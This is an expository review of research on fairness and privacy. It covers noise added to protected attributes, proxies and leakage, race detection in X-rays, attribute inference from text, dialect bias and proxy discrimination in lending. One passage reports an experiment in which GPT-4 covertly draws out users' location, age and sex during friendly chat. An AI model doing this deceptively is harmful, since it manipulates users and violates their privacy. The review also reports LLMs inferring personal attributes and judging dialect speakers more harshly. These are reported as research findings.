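Suppose that, among people with some feature value, A has a surplus of 350 and B has a deficit of 150. A model trained on the true data accepts A and rejects B. With enough noise, the A records mislabelled as B outweigh the correctly labelled B records, and the model accepts both groups. This happens when e^ε falls to 350 / 150, or ε to about 0.85. If B's deficit were larger than A's surplus, strong noise would make the model reject both groups. For people with the same features, noise can therefore remove a difference in treatment but cannot create or reverse one.

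The overall gap behaves in the same way if there are no proxies, meaning that the other features are independent of the group. Whenever noise equalises the treatment of people with some feature value, it changes the decision for an equal share of either group, so the gap shrinks towards zero and never passes it. In a synthetic data set of this kind, which includes the surpluses of 350 and −150, the gap began to close at ε = 0.85 and stronger noise removed it.

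At ε = 0, half of the group labels are wrong, so the column contains no information and adding this much noise is equivalent to removing the column. Proxies therefore have the same effects under strong noise as they do after removal.

### How noise can reverse a gap

With proxies, the overall gap can pass zero. One of the synthetic data sets shows how. It has a single feature with three values, and scaled to 1,000 people, 500 in each group, it looks like this:

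| Feature value | A: favourable | A: unfavourable | B: favourable | B: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 240 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 170 | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A model that follows the majority rejects everyone with value 0 and accepts everyone with value 2. At value 1, it accepts group A, where the majority is 170 to 30 for acceptance, and rejects group B, where the majority is 200 to 170 for rejection. It therefore accepts 230 of the 500 people in group A (46%) and 30 of the 500 in group B (6%).

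With noise at ε = 1, the records labelled "B" among people with value 1 consist of 73% of B's own and 27% of A's. About 170 of these records are favourable and 154 unfavourable, so the model now accepts group B at value 1 as well. Because 370 of B's 500 members have that value, B's acceptance rate rises from 6% to 80%, while A's stays at 46%. The gap therefore changes from 40 points against B to 34 points against A. In the actual experiment, which averaged 100 runs of a random forest, a standard type of model, the disparity went from 0.39 against one group to 0.33 against the other.

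The reversal depends on the feature being a proxy. If value 1 had been equally common in both groups, accepting B at that value would have closed the gap exactly. In another synthetic set, 70 of B's unfavourable records have value 1 instead of value 0, which brings the share of B with value 1 to 88%. Reversing the decision in this set takes stronger noise, with ε below about 0.34, but affects more people. The measured disparity went from 0.39 against B to 0.46 against A, so the noise reversed the gap and widened it.

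Removing the group column from the table above has the same result as adding noise to it, because the pooled records at value 1 are favourable by 340 to 230, so the noise is not the only possible cause. In the past decisions, 46% of group A and 40% of group B had a favourable outcome. That 6-point gap became a gap of 40 points in one model and 34 points in the opposite direction in the other, because the majority rule gives everybody with the same feature value the same decision, even when the evidence is narrowly balanced. The noisy model treats people with the same feature value alike, so whether it discriminates against group A depends on whether the feature is a legitimate reason for the decision.

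In a third synthetic set, the whole disparity comes from a proxy, which is the more familiar problem. The feature has two values, and the model accepts everyone with one and rejects everyone with the other. The favourable value belongs to 94% of group A and 68% of group B, so the disparity is 0.26. It stays at 0.26 at every level of noise because the model never uses the group.

### Results on real records

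The reversals come from data sets that Makhlouf and Arcolezi built to produce them. On real records, noise mostly reduced the gap modestly. Among 5,915 Florida defendants rated high or low risk by COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, the disparity between Black and other defendants in predicted low-risk ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.15. In LSAC, a data set on US law students, the disparity between Black and other students in predictions of who would pass the bar exam fell from 0.13 to 0.09. About 70% of each gap remained. Strong noise nearly removes the attribute, so most of the remaining gap must come from the other columns.

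The gaps also closed in different ways. In COMPAS, Black defendants received favourable predictions as often as before, and the rate for everyone else fell. In the Adult income data, women's rate rose from 91% to 93% and men's did not change. The results differ because noise blends the two groups, and the more common outcome in the data then tends to prevail. Only about a quarter of the COMPAS records have a favourable outcome, so blending tends to lower the rate of the group that was ahead. About four fifths are favourable in the version of Adult that the researchers used, so blending tends to raise the rate of the group that was behind. A fall in disparity can therefore mean better treatment for the disadvantaged group or only worse treatment for the other.

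The results were unstable on the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants. The researchers attribute this to the failure of uniform discrimination. Among applicants with a troubled credit history, 89% of women and 79% of men counted as good risks, but among those who had always repaid, 59% of women and 68% of men did. When the disadvantaged group changes like this, the theorems on overall disparity no longer apply. The data set is also small, so some of the instability may be due to chance.

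Randomised response is designed for privacy, and any effect on fairness is a by-product. In *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025) looked for the noise that reduces unfairness most for a given ε. They derived a formula for attributes with two values and a search procedure for those with more. They report that their method outperforms existing ones across several data sets, with accuracy close to that of models trained without noise. However, they measure unfairness as the gap in outcomes between groups defined by the noisy labels, and wrong labels shrink that gap even when nobody's outcome changes. With two equally large groups and ordinary randomised response at ε = 1, it falls to 46% of its true size. To connect this gap to decisions, they prove that training on data with a smaller gap gives a fairer model, but only for models that no alternative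 beats on both accuracy and fairness.

### Adding noise to several attributes

One response to proxies is to privatise them too. In *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023) compared adding noise to the protected attribute alone with adding it to a set of personal attributes, such as race, sex and age. In one test, strong noise on the protected attribute reduced the disparity from 0.23 to 0.15, while strong noise on the whole set reduced it to 0. They attribute the difference to proxies, because the other attributes preserved part of the disparity until noise made them uninformative as well.

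They also found that covering several attributes needs less privacy, in the sense of a larger ε. In one data set, the gap disappeared at ε = 2 with several noisy attributes but only at ε = 0.1 with one. This comparison is less convincing, because the same ε does not mean the same amount of noise. The method they used treats each combination of values as a single answer. If that answer has k possible values, the device reports the true one with probability

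e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1).

Three yes/no attributes have eight combinations. At ε = 2, the device reports the right combination 51% of the time and the right race 72% of the time, compared with 88% if race were the only noisy attribute. Some of the extra fairness may therefore come from a noisier race column rather than from hiding proxies. The comparison of 0.15 with 0 avoids this problem because strong noise has practically erased race in both cases. Another possible explanation is that the model has few informative inputs left and gives nearly everyone the same decision, which closes any gap but makes the model useless.

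Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, found much smaller effects. They were responding to studies in which a trusted organisation added noise during training, which reduced accuracy most for disadvantaged groups. They tested seven methods of adding noise locally, each time to four attributes, which in the Adult dataset were gender, race, age and native country. The difference between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions fell from 0.37 to 0.34, and women's rate as a percentage of men's rose from 44% to 48%. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

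The number of columns left without noise probably explains much of the contrast. Makhlouf and colleagues used four inputs from COMPAS and added noise to all but the number of previous offences. Arcolezi and colleagues used ten from Adult and left six unaltered. Ceccon and colleagues found that the other columns in Adult nearly determine gender, so adding noise to gender and three weaker proxies leaves most of the information about gender intact.

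When a device adds noise to several attributes separately, the values of ε add up, so a total budget has to be divided between the attributes, usually equally. Arcolezi and colleagues propose dividing it in proportion to each attribute's number of possible values, and they found that this kept the improvement in fairness on Adult even with a very large total ε. The improvement probably comes largely from almost erasing gender, even when the nominal privacy is weak. Gender has 2 of the 122 possible values across the four attributes, so with a total ε of 10 it receives 0.16, and the device reports it correctly 54% of the time. With equal shares, it would receive 2.5 and be reported correctly 92% of the time.

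In both sets of experiments, noise sometimes made a model less fair. On Texas health insurance data, Arcolezi and colleagues' model was already 17 percentage points more accurate for the group they classed as disadvantaged, and noise widened this difference to 30 points. Makhlouf and colleagues found that noise could create a gap in a model that had hardly any to begin with.

Arcolezi and colleagues argue for covering proxies as well because the GDPR may count them as personal information, which would need the same level of protection. The GDPR may indeed count proxies as personal information, but they would not necessarily need the same protection, because the stricter rules of Article 9 apply only to special category data.

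### Measuring what correlated attributes leak

These studies measure fairness, not how much privacy the noise provides once an observer uses the correlations. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025) measures that privacy directly. The attacker is a data collector who follows the rules but is curious, and who knows from public data how attributes correlate. The attacker uses a noisy value of one attribute, such as whether a person wears a necklace, to guess another, such as sex.

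The measure of leakage is the natural logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio that any noisy value can provide. It cannot exceed either the ε of the attribute that the attacker sees or the leakage from the same attribute without noise. An unprivatised proxy therefore leaks the full logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is ln 9, or 2.2, for the proxy in the earlier example. Adding the ε of 1 for the noisy answer gives 3.2, and e^3.2 is 24.5, the combined likelihood ratio that gives the 96% probability.

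If 90% of members and 10% of non-members have that proxy, and the device also adds noise to it with ε = 1, the proxy's likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.2 and its leakage from 2.2 to 0.8. The two noisy answers together give odds of 5.9 to 1, or a probability of 86%. To keep the total leakage at 1, the device would have to use an ε of about 0.56 for each answer. With ten such proxies, independent within each group, it would need an ε of about 0.11 for every answer and would report the truth only 53% of the time.

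Real attributes are usually much less revealing than that. Jayawardana and colleagues added noise to every attribute in four data sets, including 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels and the records of 70,000 heart patients. They repeated each record 50 times to get stable estimates, then compared how often each noisy value occurred among people with different true values of the target attribute. At ε = 1, most leakages were close to zero. Smiling revealed almost nothing about sex. Wearing a necklace revealed more as the noise decreased, up to a leakage of about 2.4, and a beard revealed more still. A leakage of 2.4 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 11, but this worst case applies to people who wear a necklace, and not wearing one reveals little about sex.

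Leakage also depends on which attribute is used to infer the other. At ε = 1, knowing whether a patient had cardiovascular disease leaked 0.34 about their cholesterol level, while cholesterol leaked only 0.18 about the disease. Ordinary correlation coefficients are the same in both directions and average over everybody, so they can miss a serious leak. In one constructed example, a fifth of people have a value of the protected attribute that always occurs with one value of the proxy, and another fifth have a value that always occurs with a different proxy value. For the remaining 60%, the proxy is uninformative. The correlation is a weak 0.36, but the leakage is the maximum possible at that noise level.

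Splitting ε equally among attributes adds more noise than necessary, because most pairs of attributes reveal little about each other. Jayawardana and colleagues could give each of 21 labels in the photographs about five times its equal share of ε and still keep every label's estimated total within the limit. They got nearly the same result when they took the correlations from a different public collection of photographs.

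This saving relies on correlations that may be out of date or come from different people. If they understate the true leakage, the device will add too little noise. Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency Triad*, give the example of a household income survey that learns the correlations in its first five states and applies them in the others. An exact calculation that allows for such differences can take time that grows exponentially with the number of values. *Dependency Triad* instead uses three numbers for each pair of attributes: one mainly for weak noise, one for strong noise, and one that corrects for rare combinations. These give an upper limit on the leakage between the two attributes. The limit holds as long as the true correlations stay within a stated margin of the known ones.

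Both papers calculate the total leakage by adding the attribute's own ε to the leakage from each of the other attributes. The sum was a close upper limit in a test on the photographs, but it can be too low when proxies reveal the attribute only in combination. Suppose a group consists of exactly the people who answer two yes/no questions differently, and that half of members and half of non-members answer "yes" to each question. Neither answer alone reveals anything about membership, so the pairwise leakages are zero, but the two together reveal it completely. Browsing histories and long lists of purchases may well contain such patterns.

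### Noise on the whole record

A stronger guarantee applies one ε to everything a person sends. *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes an efficient way to do this. An initial group of people sends all their attributes, with ε divided among the attributes, and the collector uses this data to estimate the correlations. Each later person's device picks one attribute at random, uses all of ε on it and generates the other values from that noisy value and the correlations. Everything the device sends therefore depends on a single noisy value.

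With such a guarantee, whatever the collector receives can multiply the odds of any fact about the person by at most e^ε, even if it contains proxies for that fact. This limit covers facts that depend on a combination of attributes, and a race or religion that nobody asked about. It does not cover data that the collector obtains elsewhere, so a lender that already knows the person's postcode can still use it as a proxy.

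The same limit applies to facts that the lender has good reason to want. Suppose 80% of applicants repay their loans, which makes the odds 4, and the lender receives only a record privatised with ε = 1. The best possible record raises the probability of repayment to 92%, and the worst lowers it to 60%. A lender that refuses only people who are more likely than not to default would therefore have to accept everyone. Noise does less harm in training data, because errors average out over many people and the model can still learn general patterns. But to apply those patterns to a particular applicant, the lender needs informative data about that person, and such data will usually include proxies.

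## Protected attributes inferred from X-ray images and written text

Deleting a protected attribute or adding noise to it means changing a column of data. X-ray images and online comments have no such column, but computer models can often infer a patient's race from an X-ray, or a writer's age or sex from a comment. The information lies in patterns across thousands of pixels or words, so it is hard to remove without damaging the content that a doctor or reader needs.

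### Race in medical images

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and a small test supports this. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, gave 480 chest X-rays, balanced by race, sex and age, to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. Their guesses about race were only marginally better than chance.

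*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The study used about 680,000 chest X-rays from three US collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta. The networks reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on patients from the other collections. Networks also predicted race from other images, with AUCs of around 0.9 for X-rays of hands and necks, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

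The researchers then tested whether the networks were inferring race from other traits, such as body build. These traits predicted race less well than the images did. Body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, diagnoses and body-mass index together gave at most 0.65. For mammograms, breast density and age gave 0.61. Removing a suspected cue from the images also made little difference. After the researchers clipped the brightest pixels, which show bone, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was 0.91 to 0.95, depending on race.

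A network trained on data in which disease was equally distributed across races had an AUC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore be more useful for predicting race than the diagnostic labels suggest. But balancing a data set usually means discarding images, which could also have lowered the AUC.

Networks could still predict race from degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels, and predictions were better than chance even at 4 by 4. One ninth of an image was usually almost as informative as all of it. Added noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Networks could also predict race from images filtered to keep only fine texture, which the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues never found a feature that accounted for the predictions, and they concluded that making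 medical models "colorblind" by removing such features could be impossible.

### What the networks detect

Tests like these can rule out only the explanations that researchers think of. Most of the explanations considered were characteristics of the patients. Gichoya and colleagues checked that the networks worked within a single hospital location and with a single type of machine, but they assumed that staff took the images the same way regardless of the patient's race.

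Later work casts doubt on that assumption. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) examined the settings used to take an X-ray. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, these settings contribute a great deal to the detection of race, especially the view. A patient who can stand is usually X-rayed from back to front, while a patient in bed is often X-rayed from front to back with a portable machine. If one group more often arrives too ill to stand, the view becomes a proxy for race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the cue is in the brightness of the pixels rather than in anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen report that a count of how many pixels have each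 shade of grey is enough to predict race, even though it contains no shapes.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the models inferred race indirectly by detecting confounders, other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations.

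A confounder that predicts race is a proxy for race, so a model that relies on one can still threaten privacy. If portable X-rays are more common among Black patients at a hospital, someone with that hospital's images can use the difference to help infer race, whatever causes it. Critics sometimes treat a confounder as proof that a model has not "really" inferred race. That is a sound objection to the claim that race is visible in the body. It is also a reason to expect the model to fail at a hospital with different practices, although the chest X-ray networks did transfer between three US collections. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

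### Whether suppressing race makes diagnosis fairer

The main concern in medicine is that a diagnostic model will use race as a shortcut, more than that someone will use an X-ray to find out a patient's race. If doctors recorded a disease more often in one group, a network can improve its training score by favouring that diagnosis when an image resembles that group's. Yang, Liu and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays and their written reports, and found that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, the gaps between groups were larger for CheXzero than for radiologists.

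The best evidence for the shortcut explanation comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, then measured how well each model's internal features predicted a patient's group and how much its error rates differed between groups. The two measures were correlated, with a coefficient of 0.71 for race and fluid around the lungs. They also tried training methods that penalise a model if its internal features reveal the group. These methods closed the gaps in error rates on patients from the same hospital with about the same overall AUC, though in some cases the models' predicted probabilities became less reliable.

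The improvement often disappeared at other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair at others, and in three more the relationship was weak. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a developer's own fairness tests. However, models whose features revealed less about a patient's group tended to be the fairest at new hospitals, which is some support for suppressing that information.

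However, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a correlation does not show that a model uses race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They trained simple classifiers on the fixed internal features of large general-purpose image models. The features distinguished Black from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83. They then subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from race. Diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.0015, compared with 0.018 when they did the same for heart failure. The gap between the racial groups with the best and worst diagnostic AUC barely changed, from 0.071 to 0.070.

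Removing signs of two heart conditions widened that gap to 0.079, because it worsened diagnosis more for some groups than for others. These results are evidence against simple linear deletion, but they do not show what complete removal would do, because a more flexible network could still predict race from the features with an AUC of 0.91 after the subtraction.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different gaps. A diagnostic model gives each image a score, and the hospital treats scores above a threshold as positive. If one group's scores run higher overall, the model can rank patients equally well within each group and still produce more false alarms in one and more missed cases in the other. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, a typical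 model raised false alarms for 28% of white patients and 13% of Hispanic patients without the finding. Among those who had the finding, it detected it in 70% of white patients and 50% of Hispanic patients.

Within each hospital, none of the 117 models showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. The test could have missed moderate differences, so this does not show that the models rank all groups equally well. False-alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. This gap changed little with pretraining. Its median was 0.096 for networks pretrained on racially balanced images and 0.092 for those pretrained on reports without demographic terms. A network with random weights and no pretraining had a gap of 0.093, so the gap does not seem to come from what the networks learned in pretraining.

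If the threshold is the problem, a hospital can change it without retraining the model, though Lotfinia and colleagues did not test this. Separate thresholds for each race would require staff to know a patient's race and treat patients differently because of it. Lotter avoided this by setting separate thresholds for the two X-ray views, which reduced the difference in missed diagnoses between racial groups.

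Sutariya and Petersen tried to remove racial cues from the image itself. They trained diagnostic models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert, with these results:

| Preparation of the image | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis | Racial gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
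| Contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

The researchers recommend cropping, which reduced both the racial information and the gap with almost no downside. However, the table provides little evidence that reducing the racial information narrowed the gap. Masking removed the most racial information but did not change the gap, while evening out the contrast removed none and narrowed the gap nearly as much as cropping. On new MIMIC-CXR patients, cropping did not reduce the racial information at all, and the gap was slightly larger.

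Studies of more elaborate methods have reported better results. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, found that training on randomly altered copies of the images made race harder to detect and the models fairer. *Stride-Net* (2026) combines several techniques to separate signs of disease from signs of race, and improved fairness on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert without loss of accuracy. The full method in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), which has a similar aim, left a gap of 10.9% on a standard measure of unequal error rates. Without the step that decorrelates the two kinds of information, the gap was 17.7% and diagnosis was slightly less accurate.

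That last comparison is the best sign so far that separating the two kinds of information can help. The result still has to hold at hospitals whose data the developers never used, because earlier methods often failed there.

### Attributes inferred from online comments

Writing contains cues that its author may not notice. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at a junction while waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre.

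Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They chose forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. Members of the research team read each profile's comments and recorded whatever they could about eight attributes. They rated their certainty and kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. Each model then received one person's comments at a time and offered up to three guesses for each attribute.

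GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses agreed with the labels on

- sex for 98% of people
- place of birth for 93%
- relationship status for 92%
- location for 86%
- age for 78%
- occupation for 72%
- education for 68%
- income for 63%

Sex and age are protected attributes in many laws, and place of birth is a strong proxy for national origin. Unlike GPT-4, the human labellers could see the name of each forum, such as one for residents of Houston, and could use a search engine for the hard cases. They needed about 112 hours, while the researchers estimate that a model does the job 240 times faster and for a hundredth of the cost. This changes who is at risk, because a person with a grudge could always read through one stranger's posts, but few people had the time or money to do so for a million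 strangers.

The 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human guesses, because the researchers did not know the true answers. It also leaves out the cases in which no human could make a confident guess. With 520 people and eight attributes, there are 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers used 1,066, or about a quarter. The test does not measure how often a model would be right about the rest.

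Chatbots can also draw out personal attributes by asking questions. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to hold a friendly conversation while secretly working out the user's home, age and sex. For ethical reasons, the users were also GPT-4, playing 20 invented people and told not to reveal these facts. The chatbot's first guess was right 59% of the time. Simulated people may reveal more or less than real ones, so the experiment mainly shows that such a chatbot was already easy to build.

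### Stripping identifiers from text

The usual protection for text is to remove explicit identifiers. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft, which replaced names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from 86%, although the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place.

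The tool worked best in the cases that human labellers had found easiest, where inference accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. In the hardest cases, where a person had to reason from indirect hints, it fell only from 69% to 62%. A direct statement such as "I live in Houston" can be deleted like a column in a dataset. Slang, spelling and mentions of the local weather are weak proxies, and an anonymiser that searches for names and numbers leaves them in the text, where a model can combine them.

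A better anonymiser would have to detect the same hints as the attacker. Staab and colleagues suggest using language models, since they are good at detecting such hints. A model could rewrite "hook turn" as "turn", but removing regional slang and personal detail also removes some of what the writer wanted to express. Published text also stays available, so a rewrite has to withstand later models as well as current ones.

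Providers could instead train their models to refuse such requests, but in 2023 they mostly had not. Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments about subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter. Refusal also cannot stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer.

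All nine models are now far less capable than the best ones. In the study, accuracy rose with model size, from 51% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the largest. The 2023 figures are therefore better read as a lower limit on what a model can infer than as an estimate of what current models achieve.

### Judgements based on dialect

A language model can treat groups differently without anyone asking it to infer an attribute. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. They adapted the matched guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

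The researchers took 2,019 tweets in the dialect and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". They inserted each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. Since the two texts have the same meaning, any consistent difference must come from the dialect.

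Hofmann and colleagues also ran the tests on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. This comparison is less controlled because the topics differ as well, but it is closer to real life, where job applicants write about different things. The two versions gave broadly consistent results, so they report them together.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When they asked openly about African Americans, the adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured most were all positive, such as "brilliant". When they instead supplied text in African American English without mentioning race, the favoured adjectives were all negative, such as "lazy". The adjectives linked to the dialect most closely resembled those Americans chose to describe African Americans in a 1933 survey.

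The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They associated its speakers with less prestigious jobs, linking the dialect most to occupations such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, with a tweet by the defendant as the only evidence, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between a life sentence and death, they chose death 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English.

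Hofmann and colleagues used Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text to test whether the models look down on any dialect, or on any text with unusual spelling. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the results. A more serious limitation is that no court decides a case on one tweet, and dialect might matter much less in a full case file. The trials therefore show that dialect can shift a model's judgement, but not how much it would in practice.

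The matched design isolates the effect of dialect, not of race. This penalty would apply to a white applicant who writes in the dialect but not to a Black applicant who writes in standard English. It would still fall mainly on one group, as with the postcode in the earlier hiring example.

Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, had no clear effect on this prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had received this training, and found that the openly stated stereotypes were much more favourable in GPT-3.5, while those linked to dialect hardly differed. They attribute this to the training data, which contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

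The newest model tested was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages describe models that are several generations old. A developer could add paired examples in both dialects to the training data. Someone would then have to repeat the matched test on the new model to see whether this worked, because asking it what it thinks of African Americans would not reveal a difference in how it treats the two dialects.

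### Predicted labels and known facts

In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) object to the belief, encouraged by results like these, that AI can infer everything from everything. They argue that many such claims rest on "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complex concept to fit data that represent it poorly or have nothing to do with it. Their list of inferences that companies now sell or use includes the employability of job applicants, inferred from video interviews. There is no record of a person's true employability to check such a score against. If the training labels came from recruiters, high accuracy only means that the model has learned to reproduce those recruiters' judgments.

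This objection is strong against employability and similar traits but weaker against the X-ray studies. Gichoya and colleagues defined race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race, so their networks had a definite answer to predict. However, race was unknown for 28% of the patients in CheXpert. A hospital can also record a patient's race differently at different admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues used the most frequent entry. The objection applies partly to the Reddit labels, because a person's age and home town are plain facts, but the researchers had only their own well-informed guesses about them.

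Even a model that predicts a well-defined attribute well can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the attribute is rare. About 5% of the patients in CheXpert are Black. A model with an AUC of about 0.96, which is a very good score on the usual measure, could flag 90% of Black patients and wrongly flag 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag 450 of the 500 who are Black and 950 of the 9,500 who are not. Only 32% of the 1,400 flagged patients would be Black.

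A stricter threshold would make the label more reliable but would miss more Black patients. The right balance depends on the use. A researcher can correct group averages for a known error rate, as with randomised response, but an insurer or employer cannot use that rate to correct one person's label. They may therefore treat someone as a member of a group to which that person does not belong.

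## Proxies in US lending

For decades, US lenders refused people loans because of their neighbourhood, whatever their own finances. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew maps of more than 200 cities that graded areas by lending risk. It marked the lowest grade in red and usually gave that grade to areas with Black residents. Refusing loans based on neighbourhood became known as redlining.

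The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed discrimination in housing loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 applies to every kind of credit. At first it covered only sex and marital status, but in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. Lenders therefore leave race out of their credit models, but the models still contain features that correlate with it, such as ZIP code, school or occupation. Whether such a feature counts as a proxy now matters more, because under a federal rule in force since July 2026, ECOA does not forbid neutral criteria merely because they disadvantage a group.

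### Features that predict repayment only through race

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used a narrow definition of a proxy. Its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) examined whether the factors in credit scores had a "differential effect" on particular groups. Three Federal Reserve economists, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), then looked for features whose predictive power came from standing in for group membership rather than from predicting repayment within any group.

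Suppose a lender has 1,000 customers in group A, of whom 10% default, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 20% default. In group A, 200 people have a prepaid phone, and in group B 800 do. Within each group, people with and without a prepaid phone default equally often. For all customers together, the figures are

- with a prepaid phone: 20 + 160 = 180 defaults among 1,000 people, or 18%
- without one: 80 + 40 = 120 defaults among 1,000 people, or 12%

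A model trained without data on group membership will treat a prepaid phone as a sign of risk, although the phone only indicates which group the borrower belongs to. Late payments, by contrast, are not a proxy in this sense if they predict default within both groups, even if one group has many more of them.

Avery, Brevoort and Canner applied the idea to a nationally representative sample of credit records, which they matched with demographic data from the Social Security Administration and a private company. They found no evidence that credit history scores served as a proxy for race or sex, but they found a limited effect by age. Credit history variables seemed to lower the scores of older people and raise those of the young.

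This is good evidence that traditional credit scores were not simply proxies for race. It does not show that the scores had no disparate impact in the legal sense, although the economists used that term for the effect they were looking for. In law, a feature can have a disparate impact even if it predicts repayment well within every group. ZIP code could easily pass the Federal Reserve's test, as it passed Prince and Schwarcz's similar one. The test also does not account for the effect of past discrimination on repayment. If lenders once steered Black borrowers into expensive loans, those loans caused some of the later defaults, and a feature that records such loans will predict default among Black borrowers too.

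### Proxy use

A different approach examines how a model uses a feature. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical bank with applicants from four ZIP codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. The bank is redlining if it accepts only applicants from the two white ZIP codes. If it instead accepts only those from one white and one Black ZIP code, it still uses a feature that predicts race, but its decisions are unrelated to race.

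In a version that is harder to detect, the bank favours the white ZIP codes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its offers then no longer correlate with race, so an auditor who compared only offer rates would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to examine the program's steps, one of which still sorts applicants by whether they live in a white or Black neighbourhood.

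Datta and colleagues therefore examine each intermediate calculation in a program. A calculation counts as proxy use if it meets two conditions:

- its result is strongly associated with the protected group
- changing the result, with everything else held fixed, can change the decision

The association between a proxy and race must hold in both directions. A person's ZIP code does not meet this condition, because it can predict their race but their race cannot predict which ZIP code they live in. Whether they live in one of the white ZIP codes does match race both ways, so a model that depends on this is using a proxy. Without the two-way condition, nearly every model with many inputs would count as using a proxy, because the inputs taken together usually predict race. Requiring a perfect match is too strict for real data, so the researchers measure the strength of the association instead.

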